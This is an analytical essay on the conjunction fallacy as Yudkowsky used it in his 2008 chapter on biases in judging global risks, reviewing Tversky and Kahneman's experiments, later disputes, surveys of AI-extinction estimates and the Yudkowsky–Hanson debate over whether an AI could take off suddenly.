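# The conjunction fallacy in Yudkowsky's "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks"

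## The experiments on conjunctions and disjunctions that the chapter drew on

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) is a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. It describes how ordinary errors of judgement distort thinking about catastrophes that could kill most or all of humanity. A section of about three pages covers the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone.

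The conjunction fallacy is a mistake because it violates the conjunction rule, a theorem that P(A and B) ≤ P(A) for any two claims A and B. Counting is enough to prove it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 women are bank tellers, and that 20 of those 50 are also active feminists. Every feminist bank teller is already in the count of bank tellers, so whatever the numbers, there can't be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. The two counts are equal only if every bank teller is a feminist. Dividing both counts by 1,000 turns them into probabilities. In symbols, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), and the last term is never negative. The rule holds even if A and B aren't independent or the event can't be repeated.

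### Linda and the die

Most of the evidence in the section comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, bright and outspoken. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared a great deal about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "bank teller" and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". Among 88 undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked the conjunction higher than "bank teller" alone. Doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability did little better, with 85% ranking the conjunction higher.

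Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice the overlap between the two statements when both appeared in the same list. When people missed it, the researchers tried to make it increasingly obvious.

| Task | Participants | Share favouring the conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements | 88 undergraduates | 89% |
| Pick the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
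| Rate both on a nine-point scale | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate both, with "bank teller" reworded as "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Pick one of the two to bet on, for an imagined $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate both on a nine-point scale | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to representativeness. People judge how probable it is that Linda is a bank teller by how closely she resembles one. Adding a detail that fits her increases the resemblance but can't increase the probability. A separate group of undergraduates ranked the statements by resemblance, and their average rankings correlated at 0.98 with the average probability rankings. When Tversky and Kahneman described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction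 rule. People don't have to decide to judge by resemblance. On Yudkowsky's account, the heuristic produces the feeling that one statement is more likely, and people don't notice that they have substituted resemblance for probability.

The die problem omits the personality sketch and the word "probable". A die with four green faces and two red ones is rolled 20 times. The participant picks a sequence and wins $25 if it turns up on successive rolls. Of 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose GRGRRR over RGRRR (almost nobody chose the third option, GRRRRR). But GRGRRR is RGRRR with a green in front, so any series of rolls that contains GRGRRR also contains RGRRR, and some series contain only RGRRR. Starting from a given roll, RGRRR has a probability of (1/3)⁴ × 2/3, or about 0.8%; the extra green multiplies that by 2/3, giving about 0.5%. GRGRRR is attractive because a third of its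 rolls are green instead of a fifth, which looks more like a mostly green die.

This error seems easier to recognize than the one about Linda. Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 other students the valid argument for the shorter sequence and an argument based on proportions, and 76% chose the valid one. In the same exercise about Linda, 65% chose the argument based on resemblance.

### Forecasters and travellers

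The experiment closest to the chapter's subject took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, where Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric means (averages that reduce the effect of a few very high answers) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, so the more demanding event was rated more than three times as probable. The effect was weaker for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, where the estimates were 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

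Here the added event, a Soviet invasion of Poland, works as a cause of the diplomatic break. The conditional probability of a break given an invasion is easier to judge than the probability of both. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the higher conditional probability raises people's estimates for the pair.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual contradicted himself, and the design doesn't show which group was further off. A good story may have inflated the 0.47% estimate, or the 0.14% estimate may have been too low because the analysts who gave it hadn't thought of ways relations might break down, such as the one involving Poland that the other version mentioned. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the result against detailed scenarios, because in the second case the detail partly corrected an underestimate.

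The insurance experiment comes from Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*. Wharton MBA students who were due to travel to Bangkok stated what they would pay for terrorism insurance, with each group pricing only one policy. Yudkowsky reports average offers of $17.19 to cover the flight from Thailand to the United States, $13.90 for the flights both ways, and $7.44 for the complete trip. Students therefore offered less for the wider policies, even though these include everything in the narrower ones.

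This experiment is the weakest of the four as evidence about how people judge probability, because it measured willingness to pay and the purchases were hypothetical. A traveller might pay more because the thought of a bomb on the plane home is frightening, without believing that a bomb is likely. The result does bear on how people spend money, but that is a separate question from what they believe.

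### Chains of events and lists of them

Overestimating the probability of a conjunction is a different error from ranking it above one of its parts, and is much easier to make. Someone who gives a 70% probability to seven successes in a row, each 90% likely, has obeyed the conjunction rule, because 70% is less than 90%. But if the successes are independent, the right answer is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

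The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, tested people on this kind of problem, and Tversky and Kahneman's review *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) gives the bets. Participants drew marbles from a bag, putting each one back before the next draw. They could bet on:

- drawing red once from a bag that is half red (probability 0.50);
- drawing red seven times running from a bag that is 90% red (0.48);
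- drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red (1 − 0.9⁷, or 0.52).

Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on the single draw, and people also preferred the single draw to at least one red in seven draws. They chose the worse bet both times. The chances of winning differed by only two percentage points in each case, so the choices show the direction of the error but little about its size.

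*Judgment under Uncertainty* attributes this to anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust it too little. Resemblance has no obvious role. In one experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 for those who saw it stop at 65. In the marble problems, the starting number is the chance on a single draw. The correct answers require large adjustments, from 90% down to 48% and from 10% up to 52%. People adjust too little in both cases, so they overestimate the chance of success on every draw and underestimate the chance of at least one success. The review concludes that people therefore overestimate the safety of a plan that needs every step to work and of a reactor that fails if any essential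 part fails.

The chapter's section leaves out a complication about disjunctions. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree, a branching diagram of the reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each branch would be the cause. Some participants got a tree with several major branches missing, so those causes belonged under "all other problems". Their estimates for that category were higher, but by much less than the missing causes warranted. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

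In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, a general account based on results like this. They proposed that people attach a strength of evidence, or support, to a *description* of an event and not to the event itself. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), where s is support. If A is unpacked into the separate ways it can happen, A₁ and A₂, the support for A is at most the sum of the supports for the parts, s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂), because people reading the list think of possibilities that the summary did not bring to mind. In one of their studies, people estimated on average that natural causes account for 58% of deaths. When people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%.

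Nothing makes this process stop at the right answer. With a fine enough list, the judged probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can add up to more than 100%. So a disjunction tends to come out too low when people judge it whole, and it can come out too high when somebody itemises it for them. "People underestimate disjunctions" is true of the marbles, where participants got one undivided question. It is not a law about every way of asking. (Cutting a chain into many stages raises a related worry, which Yudkowsky later named the multiple-stage fallacy.)

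### What people take the question to mean

The main objection to the Linda problem is that the participants may have made no mistake. When "bank teller" appears next to "bank teller and feminist", a cooperative reader may well take the first to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist, which would make the ranking most participants gave sensible. Or the reader may take "probable" to mean "plausible", as people often do in conversation. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer made this second argument in 1999, proposing that participants infer a non-mathematical meaning from the way the problem is presented.

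Tversky and Kahneman checked whether people were misreading the single statement as ruling out the other. They gave practising physicians cases such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by likelihood. On average, 91% ranked an untypical symptom combined with a typical one above the untypical symptom alone. The instructions stated that the patient could have several of the conditions, and 60 of the 62 physicians who answered a follow-up question said they had not taken the single symptom to be the only one. Misreading is an even less plausible explanation for the forecasters' answers. As Yudkowsky's blog post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group saw only one statement, so nobody had a reason to read "suspension" as "suspension but no invasion".

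Later experiments tried to rule out the misreadings. Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002), in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, used bets and unambiguously conjunctive statements, and found the fallacy as often under betting instructions as under the usual ones. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson (2004), in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, designed bets to discourage the "and not" reading, and violations were still frequent. People choosing a bet have little reason to pick a statement that is merely plausible. Misreading may account for part of the Linda figure, but it can't account for these results.

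The objectors have a stronger case when the questions ask about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. When the questions asked how many of 100 men instead, the share fell to 25%. When students also estimated the number of men over 55 first, it fell to 11%. Tversky and Kahneman think that counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer think that "how many" removes the ambiguity, since it can't mean "how plausible". But "what percentage" can't mean that either, and most students still got it wrong, so Tversky and Kahneman's explanation looks better, at least for this problem.

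Hertwig and Kahneman then ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, to test whether frequency wording eliminates the effect. In their 2001 report, the effect survived in some frequency versions but not in others, and the two sides still disagreed about why. Yudkowsky writes that the fallacy has survived every experimental test meant to disprove it, and cites Sides and colleagues. That is fair for the misreadings, but he doesn't indicate that a change of wording can bring the error rate down to 11%.

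### Where the dispute stands

Hardly anyone now doubts that people often rank conjunctions as more probable than their parts. It is less clear why they do it, and how often they do it outside problems designed to provoke the error. In 2021, Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated the Mellers experiments in a preregistered study with 1,032 participants. The Linda problem produced the effect again, and they found no support for the idea that an ambiguous "and" caused it. The problem about James, another character from the same study, produced no effect. *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2010) paid people for correct answers and let some of them consult each other in groups of two or three. The error was less common with payment, and rarer still in the groups.

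The conjunction fallacy is better supported as a finding than representativeness is as its explanation. Costello and Watts (2016) collect the evidence against representativeness in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*. In one experiment they describe, Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen asked about the eyes and hair of aliens on imaginary planets, for which nobody has a stereotype. People erred as often as on Linda-type problems with matching probabilities. They also erred as often when the conjunction joined a fact about Linda to a fact about a different person.

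Costello and Watts propose that people reason by the rules of probability, with noise. To judge how likely A is, a person samples remembered episodes and counts those in which A happened, but misreads each one with a small probability d. The average estimate is then (1 − 2d)P(A) + d, and the same formula applies to the conjunction. Suppose that P(A) is 5%, P(A and B) is 4% and d is 10%. The average estimates are 14% and 13.2%, which are so close that random variation will make the conjunction's estimate higher nearly half the time, even though the person isn't judging by resemblance. The account fits the wide spread of error rates, from 10% or less for some pairs of events to 85% for others, because the rate should be highest where the conjunction is nearly as probable as its less probable part.

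In its basic form, though, the model can't produce a fallacy rate above 50%, since the average estimate for the conjunction never exceeds the average for the part. The rate in the Linda problem is far higher, and the 2016 paper extends the model to reach such rates. The Istanbul forecasts are also hard to explain with the basic version, because the typical estimate was higher for the conjunction than for the part. If noise were the only cause, an extra detail would often fail to lower an estimate, which is a milder error than raising it.

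Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, go further and deny that most of these answers are errors. They argue that the conjunction rule suits dice and lotteries, where everyone has the same information and nobody learns anything from an outcome, but that in ordinary life people expect to learn from what happens and judge likelihood by how little an outcome would surprise them. They prove that adding an event can raise likelihood in this sense. In two experiments, the conjunction effect shrank when they reduced the scope for learning.

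This may well describe what people are doing, but it is less convincing as a defence of their answers. The quantity in the proof is not probability, and the counting argument for the conjunction rule does not depend on assuming that we learn nothing from outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman had already considered surprise in 1983. Hearing that a tennis champion lost the first set is more surprising than hearing that she lost the first set and won the match, but they wrote that it would still be absurd to bet on the less surprising outcome.

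## What the chapter argues, from the 2006 drafts to the 2008 text

### The draft on the SL4 mailing list

Yudkowsky first shared a draft of the section on the conjunction fallacy on SL4, a mailing list about the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines smarter than people begin to transform the world. In the spring of 2006 a subscriber asked him what he thought of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who had published *The Singularity Is Near* the year before. Yudkowsky replied on 3 May with *Re: Anti-singularity spam* (2006), which contained the draft and then applied its argument to Kurzweil.

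He wrote that "someone will create AI" is necessarily more probable than "someone will create AI by reverse-engineering the human brain". In the same way, smarter-than-human intelligence is more likely to come about at all than to come about through people merging with their AIs, first through brain-computer interfaces and later through medical nanotechnology. His largest criticism of the book was that it had far too many details to be true.

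Yudkowsky acknowledged that a physics textbook is detailed too, so he ought to pick one of Kurzweil's details and argue at length that it was wrong. Instead, he said only that he found Kurzweil's predictions probable when stated vaguely, but the justifications improbable. He added that readers had no reason to take his word for it.

The caveat is right because each new detail multiplies the probability of the whole by its own conditional probability, given everything before it. If a hundred textbook statements are each 99.9% likely given the ones before, the probability that all of them are true is about 90%. For ten guesses at 80% each, it is about 11%. A reader therefore can't infer much from the number of details without judging how likely each one is. A reader who only wants to know whether AI is coming also doesn't need the whole book to be true, because AI could arrive even if nobody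 ever reverse-engineers a brain.

Another subscriber, Richard Loosemore, replied the same day in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (2006). He made the familiar objection that people read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist". He also discussed an experiment that Yudkowsky had quoted from Tversky and Kahneman. One group of students estimated the probability of a flood anywhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and another group estimated the probability of a California earthquake causing such a flood. The second group gave the higher probability. Loosemore suggested that the first group might never have thought of earthquakes as a cause of floods, though he said he hadn't tested this.

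His more interesting objection concerned forecasters. He wrote that the criticism is fair if they are multiplying probabilities and getting it wrong. But they may instead be offering a cluster of factors that could each contribute to an outcome, or several partly independent arguments for it, without asserting that every item is true. Suppose a forecaster has three independent arguments for a conclusion, each with a 50% chance of being sound, and any one of them would be enough. The chance that at least one is sound is 87.5%, and a fourth argument would raise it. The chance that all three are sound is 12.5%.

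Yudkowsky's answer of 25 August, *Re: The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (2006), was mostly about whether Loosemore knew the field. Loosemore had tried the die problem and picked the wrong sequence after noticing its proportion of greens. Yudkowsky pointed out that this was the standard result, with the standard explanation, and told him to read the literature. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about the misreading of "bank teller", since experiments had already tested it. But his message didn't address the point about clusters of reasons, which no experiment on Linda could settle because it depends on what a particular forecaster is claiming. On 26 August, Loosemore reposted his May message in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006).

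### From the draft to the book

By then Yudkowsky had shared the whole chapter, announcing it on 4 June in *Two draft papers* (2006) along with a companion chapter on AI, and asking readers to report any gross mistakes. The economist Robin Hanson (2006), in a reply with the same title, called the chapter on biases excellent but criticised the one on AI. He couldn't see why a single isolated AI would go suddenly from negligible to overwhelming power. He argued that this would require both a far more effective way of producing knowledge and a way of sharing it inside the system that was vastly easier than sharing it with outsiders. Hanson thought both were logically possible but saw no reason to expect them. He was using the method that the biases chapter recommends, which is to name the conditions a scenario needs and ask how likely they are.

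Unlike the May text, the draft of 31 August, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), includes the Linda problem's full list of eight statements and a paragraph on possible misreadings, including the one Loosemore had raised. It also restores the bet on the die, which Yudkowsky had cut from an earlier version and posted in May among the deleted passages. In that deleted passage he wrote that 76% of the participants switched their choice after hearing the correct argument, but Tversky and Kahneman had shown the arguments to different students, so nobody switched. The restored version omits the claim.

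Yudkowsky didn't restore the flood experiment or the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's remark that a story can be no more probable than its weakest link. Fischhoff added that lawyers exploit people's failure to notice this by putting the weakest link early and ending with several points that nobody can dispute.

Yudkowsky's most important addition is the discussion of disjunctions. In May the section ended with vivid threats and detailed reassurances. By the end of August he had added the argument that people underestimate the probability of events that can happen in many ways, and that human extinction is one of them. The 2008 text is almost the same as the August draft.

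### Paying for vivid threats

Yudkowsky suggests that people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent China from waging nanotechnological war than for an engineering project to defend against nanotechnological attack from any source, even though the latter includes an attack from China. He thinks it would be even more valuable to make humanity harder to wipe out by any threat, for instance by colonising space. His real-world example comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who observed before and after the 2005 hurricane in New Orleans that the American government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism. This took resources away from emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

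The conjunction rule guarantees that the broader threat is at least as probable as the narrower one, but the broader defence isn't necessarily the better purchase. Suppose the risk of an attack from China is 2% and the risk from all sources is 5%. Diplomacy that halves the first risk removes one percentage point, while engineering that cuts the second by a tenth removes only half a point. The broader defence is the better choice if it cuts its risk by about the same proportion for the same money, but that needs separate evidence.

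The psychological half of the claim is a conjecture. Its closest support is the insurance experiment, in which travellers made only hypothetical purchases. In a later experiment, people made nearly the opposite mistake. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent risks, to minimise the chance that any of the disasters would happen. The 783 participants in the first experiment knew the probability of each disaster and how much the money would reduce it.

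Humanity has to survive all three, so the overall chance of survival is the product of the three separate chances. Other things being equal, this makes it worth spending more on the risk that humanity is *least* likely to survive. Suppose two risks have survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the first chance to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6% (9% × 40%). Raising the second to 80% gives only 3.2% (4% × 80%), although the improvement looks far bigger. Participants responded reasonably well to how much good the money would do, but they paid too little attention to the starting chances and spread the money too evenly. Other ways of presenting the problem, including some that emphasised survival, produced the same pattern. Overly narrow spending therefore isn't the only mistake to worry about. The descriptions weren't designed to differ in vividness, so the experiment can't show whether a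 frightening story would have concentrated the spending.

### Reassurances with many parts

The same reasoning applies to arguments that a danger is nothing to worry about. Yudkowsky imagines someone who dismisses a risk by citing five propositions, A to E, when humanity could die out if any one of them proved false. In his example, a UN commission develops nanotechnology first and keeps it from spreading until there is a defensive shield that can stop every accidental or malicious outbreak, and this situation lasts indefinitely. The details make the story comforting, but each one is another thing that has to go right. If there are five details and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of 59%.

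This holds when safety requires every part, but the conclusion reverses when any one part would be enough. Five independent safeguards that each work 90% of the time will all fail only once in 100,000 times, and adding a sixth makes people safer. In ordinary English, "we are safe because of A, B, C, D and E" can mean either thing, so a critic has to find out which one the speaker means before multiplying. The safeguards also have to be independent, because five that depend on the same power supply may all fail at once.

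Even where the story needs every part, 59% is only the probability that events will follow it. The probability of safety may be higher, because nanotechnological weapons might be impractical, or nobody might want to use them. Yudkowsky allows for this by writing that a failure "potentially" extinguishes the species. His argument shows that such a story isn't proof of safety, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the danger.

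### Extinction as a disjunction

Yudkowsky then turns to the general finding that people overestimate the probability of conjunctions and underestimate the probability of disjunctions. His two examples have the same odds as the marble bets. In the first, seven events with a 90% probability each must all occur. In the second, at least one of seven events with a 10% probability each must occur. If the events are independent, the answers are 0.48 and 0.52. They add up to 1 because a 90% chance of success is a 10% chance of failure, and either all seven events succeed or at least one fails.

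Yudkowsky doesn't mention independence, but his results depend on it. The chance of at least one of the seven failures would be only 10% if they always happened together, and 70% if no two could happen together.

Yudkowsky applies this to business. A founder has to judge how likely it is that funding, staff and customers will all be there, and how likely it is that at least one fatal problem will turn up. He thinks misjudging these odds may help explain why only 44% of new businesses survive four years. The figure shows that failure is common, but not that the founders expected otherwise. According to a footnote, it covers all new businesses, including small restaurants.

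Yudkowsky describes human extinction in the next century as a disjunctive event, since any of the risks in the book could cause it, or something that nobody foresaw. But he writes that a list of alternatives makes an "awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy". He quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who says that lawyers avoid giving a jury several possible accounts of what happened and instead tell a single connected story.

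Extinction has this logical form, but its probability depends on the size of the separate risks, and seven independent risks of 0.1% each come to only 0.7%. The claim that people underestimate it is also less certain than the arithmetic. In the marble bets, participants knew the chance on each draw and failed to combine the draws properly. Nobody knows the chance of extinction from each cause, so people may overestimate or underestimate the separate risks before they combine them. A book with a chapter for each catastrophe also breaks extinction down into its causes, which tends to raise people's estimates and can raise them too far.

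### Judgements of extinction since 2008

Yudkowsky wrote that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks, and that there should be. There is some now, but it seems to include no experiment designed to test whether added detail, vividness or a list of causes changes how probable people think extinction is. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied 2,507 people, but they examined how bad people think extinction would be.

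The closest thing to a test comes from surveys done for another purpose. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts asked some machine-learning researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. It asked others for the probability that human *inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable, but its median estimate was twice as high. The larger 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), repeated both questions and added a third with a time limit. Each researcher answered at most one of the three.

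| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321) |
| Human inability to control future AI | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661) |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | – | median 5%, mean 14.4% (655) |

AI Impacts suggested that the 2022 result might be due to chance or to representativeness. Chance now looks unlikely, because the gap between the 2023 means is about 2.7 times its standard error (the typical size of a gap produced by chance alone) and the medians were the same in both years. The time limit, which narrows the event without suggesting a cause, didn't raise the estimates.

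This resembles the result with the Istanbul forecasters and is ambiguous in the same way. "Inability to control" may make a better story, or it may remind researchers of a danger they overlooked when answering the general question. In the second case, the error is in the lower figure. Either way, the surveys are reasonable evidence that naming a cause can raise experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

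The evidence on disjunctions is less favourable to Yudkowsky. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, discussed existential risks for four months. They estimated the probability, by 2100, of catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median estimates were 4% for nuclear war, 2.13% for AI, 1.8% for biological causes and 0.05% for non-human causes such as asteroids. These add up to about 8%, and their median for all causes was 9.05%, so there is no sign that they underestimated the total relative to its parts. The comparison is imperfect, because medians needn't add up and the total can include causes that weren't asked about separately. The superforecasters had also considered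 the causes one by one, which most people asked about extinction have not.

Members of the public don't give obviously low figures either. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found a median estimate for extinction this century of 5% in two American samples and 15% in a Chinese one. An earlier survey of 80 experts on extinction found a median of 6%. If the experts are roughly right, most people aren't greatly underestimating the risk, though nobody can check the experts' estimates.

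One comparison in the study suggests that unpacking may raise estimates. The median was 5% in a 2024 sample whose question mentioned no causes, and 12% in the control group of a 2023 sample whose question listed nuclear war, an asteroid, AI and an engineered pandemic as examples. But these were different people a year apart, and another group, which saw the same list after training in how to weigh probabilities against stakes, gave a median of 5%. Coleman and colleagues call for a direct comparison between questions about extinction in general and questions about a single cause.

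Any such experiment will have to deal with unstable estimates. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI could differ by nearly six orders of magnitude between two ways of asking, far more than a doubling from 5% to 10%. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other improbable events.

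### Fiction, and accusing other people of bias

Two sections after the conjunction fallacy, Yudkowsky extends his point about detail to novels and films. Journalists who write about AI often bring up the *Terminator* films, which they know are invented but treat as something that has happened once and might happen again. He calls this generalising from fictional evidence, and explains it as a mixture of anchoring and availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A novelist needs concrete detail to be convincing, but in a forecast "every added detail is an extra burden". A footnote links this to the good-story bias that Nick Bostrom proposed in 2001. Bostrom suggested that people find a future realistic when it resembles an entertaining plot, and so neglect dull possibilities such as humanity dying out suddenly without a fight.

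Yudkowsky's evidence is that even absurd anchors affect estimates. When people guessed the year Einstein first visited the United States, considering 1215 or 1992 first influenced their guesses as much as considering more plausible years did. He infers that a whole film must have a much larger effect, but he cites no experiment in which watching a film changed people's forecasts. The direction of the effect isn't obvious either. Elsewhere in the chapter, he suggests that people may neglect existential risks because the world is saved in the end in films. The same film could therefore make a war with robots seem more likely and extinction seem less likely.

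Near the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky warns readers against using these biases to attack opponents. Every uncomfortable truth will seem to fit some psychological error, he argues, so a critic should first show that the opponent has the facts wrong. If the facts are right, the psychology doesn't matter. He thinks an accusation of the conjunction fallacy is harder to abuse than most, because it leads the accuser to list the details that supposedly make the story improbable, which other people can then dispute. He had set himself this standard in the message about Kurzweil but hadn't met it.

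The chapter's clearest example of an overly detailed forecast is Yudkowsky's own. He had once said there was a 90% chance that somebody would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018, and by 2008 this seemed to him "complete gibberish". He had told SL4 in 2006 that he learned about heuristics and biases only in 2003, and then had to throw out all his earlier futurism. In the chapter he presents the forecast as a case of adding details without noticing that each one made it less probable. It looks at least as much like overconfidence, since it left only 10% for every other outcome, including AI arriving later or never. Yudkowsky covers overconfidence separately, with an experiment in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer, and were wrong 43% of the time.

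## How early writing on AI risk used the argument, 2007 to 2018

Yudkowsky announced the chapter in 2006, together with its companion on AI, and advised anyone who planned to read both to start with the one on biases. People with no particular interest in AI also read the chapter. In *Heuristics and Biases*, Casnocha (2007), who was a friend of Yudkowsky's, called it the best discussion of the subject he had read and recommended it to anyone who wanted to understand errors in reasoning.

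The argument about details and disjunctions seems to have reached writing on AI mostly through sources other than Yudkowsky's paper. Yudkowsky repeated it in blog posts and a talk. His colleagues at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made similar points but cited Tversky and Kahneman for them.

### A rule for checking stories

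*Burdensome Details* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a blog post of 20 September, reused the chapter's examples of the die, the Istanbul forecasts and the nanotechnological war with China. The post's notes cite Tversky and Kahneman but not the chapter. Yudkowsky left out disjunctions and extinction, and added advice to take a story apart and ask, for each detail separately, how anyone knows it.

Each of the Istanbul forecasters saw only one version of the question, so they had no contradiction to spot. Yudkowsky thinks they needed to be alarmed by the word "and", and to cut their estimates by a factor of at least four. A factor of four is about right, since it would lower the 0.47% estimate to 0.12%, just below the 0.14% for the suspension alone. He also suggests that they could have thought about the possible reasons for a suspension, because the question covered a suspension for *any* reason.

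Lowering the estimate helps only if the story about Poland had inflated it. If the other group had instead overlooked causes, lowering it could make a sound estimate worse.

Yudkowsky also advises adding up "absurdities", which he measures in bits, with each bit halving the probability. His example is a 1981 experiment in which 68% of participants thought Ronald Reagan more likely to support unwed mothers *and* cut support to local governments than to support unwed mothers at all. If the cuts have a probability of 1/2, or 1 bit, and the support for mothers has a probability of 1/16, or 4 bits, together they come to 5 bits, or about 3%. People seem to average the two instead, which would give 2.5 bits, or about 18%, so adding the plausible claim makes the prediction seem more likely.

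The sum is correct only if the second claim's absurdity is measured assuming the first is true. A commenter, JoshSN, suggested that Reagan might support unwed mothers as part of a deal to get his cuts. If he would support them only as part of that deal, the cuts add nothing and the total stays at 4 bits. The total can never fall below 4, so the conjunction rule still holds. But some details add almost no absurdity, so Yudkowsky's closing line, "There is no straw that lacks the power to break your back", is too strong.

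The advice is most useful when several claims are presented together. Yudkowsky describes talking to an admirer of a futurist who believed that universes replicate through black holes, which advanced civilisations manufacture because universes have evolved to make them do so. He answered that universes are more likely to replicate for any reason at all than in this particular way. Evidence that universes replicate is not evidence that civilisations are involved, but people can easily count it as support for both claims when one story combines them.

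A commenter named Richard objected that people who tell detailed stories about the future usually mean that *something like this* will happen. *Frankenstein* has almost no chance of coming true as written, but it conveys the danger of reckless experiments better than a general warning would. Richard conceded that some readers will mistake the fictional details for the claim. As with Loosemore's objection the year before, the answer depends on what the storyteller is asserting. A forecaster can make that clear by saying which parts of the story could be wrong without affecting the conclusion.

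### Several reasons to expect a sudden takeoff

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated whether an AI could become overwhelmingly powerful in days or weeks by improving itself, a question Hanson had raised in 2006. Yudkowsky called this "FOOM", or a hard takeoff. In his December post *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he explained why he was willing to predict something so far outside ordinary experience. The post repeats the chapter's quotation about lawyers who avoid offering juries alternatives. The chapter had used disjunctions to list different events that could each cause extinction, but in the post Yudkowsky uses them to list different reasons for expecting one event, much as Loosemore had said forecasters might do.

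The reasons are short enough to print on a T-shirt:

- If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, what happens when computers do the research?
- Human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees but are far more powerful, so small improvements in design must bring large gains.
- Human brains are only four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and an AI might suddenly get a thousand times as much computing power.

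Yudkowsky doesn't think a slogan is enough, so he works through an argument in detail and then checks whether it can be compressed again. If it can, he takes this as a sign that the argument doesn't need every detail to be true. He adds that the three slogans are to some extent disjunctive, because a hard takeoff could happen for any one of these reasons alone.

This test is flawed because a short argument can still have many assumptions. The slogan about research depends on computers being able to do the research, and on each improvement making the next one easy enough to find. The comparison with chimpanzees was meant to establish most of this, so the two reasons aren't separate. One commenter challenged the slogan about size by pointing out that bottlenose dolphins have twice the brain volume of other dolphins, and about as much as humans, without being massively more powerful.

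Yudkowsky's other device is the "antiprediction", a claim that sounds bold only because people pay too much attention to a small part of the range of possibilities. A man interviewed about a new Australian lottery put his odds of winning at fifty-fifty, because either he would win or he wouldn't. "You won't win" may sound to him like a prediction that needs evidence, but it only reflects the millions of losing combinations. Yudkowsky thinks "aliens won't have a sense of humour" is similar. (One commenter disagreed, on the grounds that useful traits may evolve many times, and humour may be useful.)

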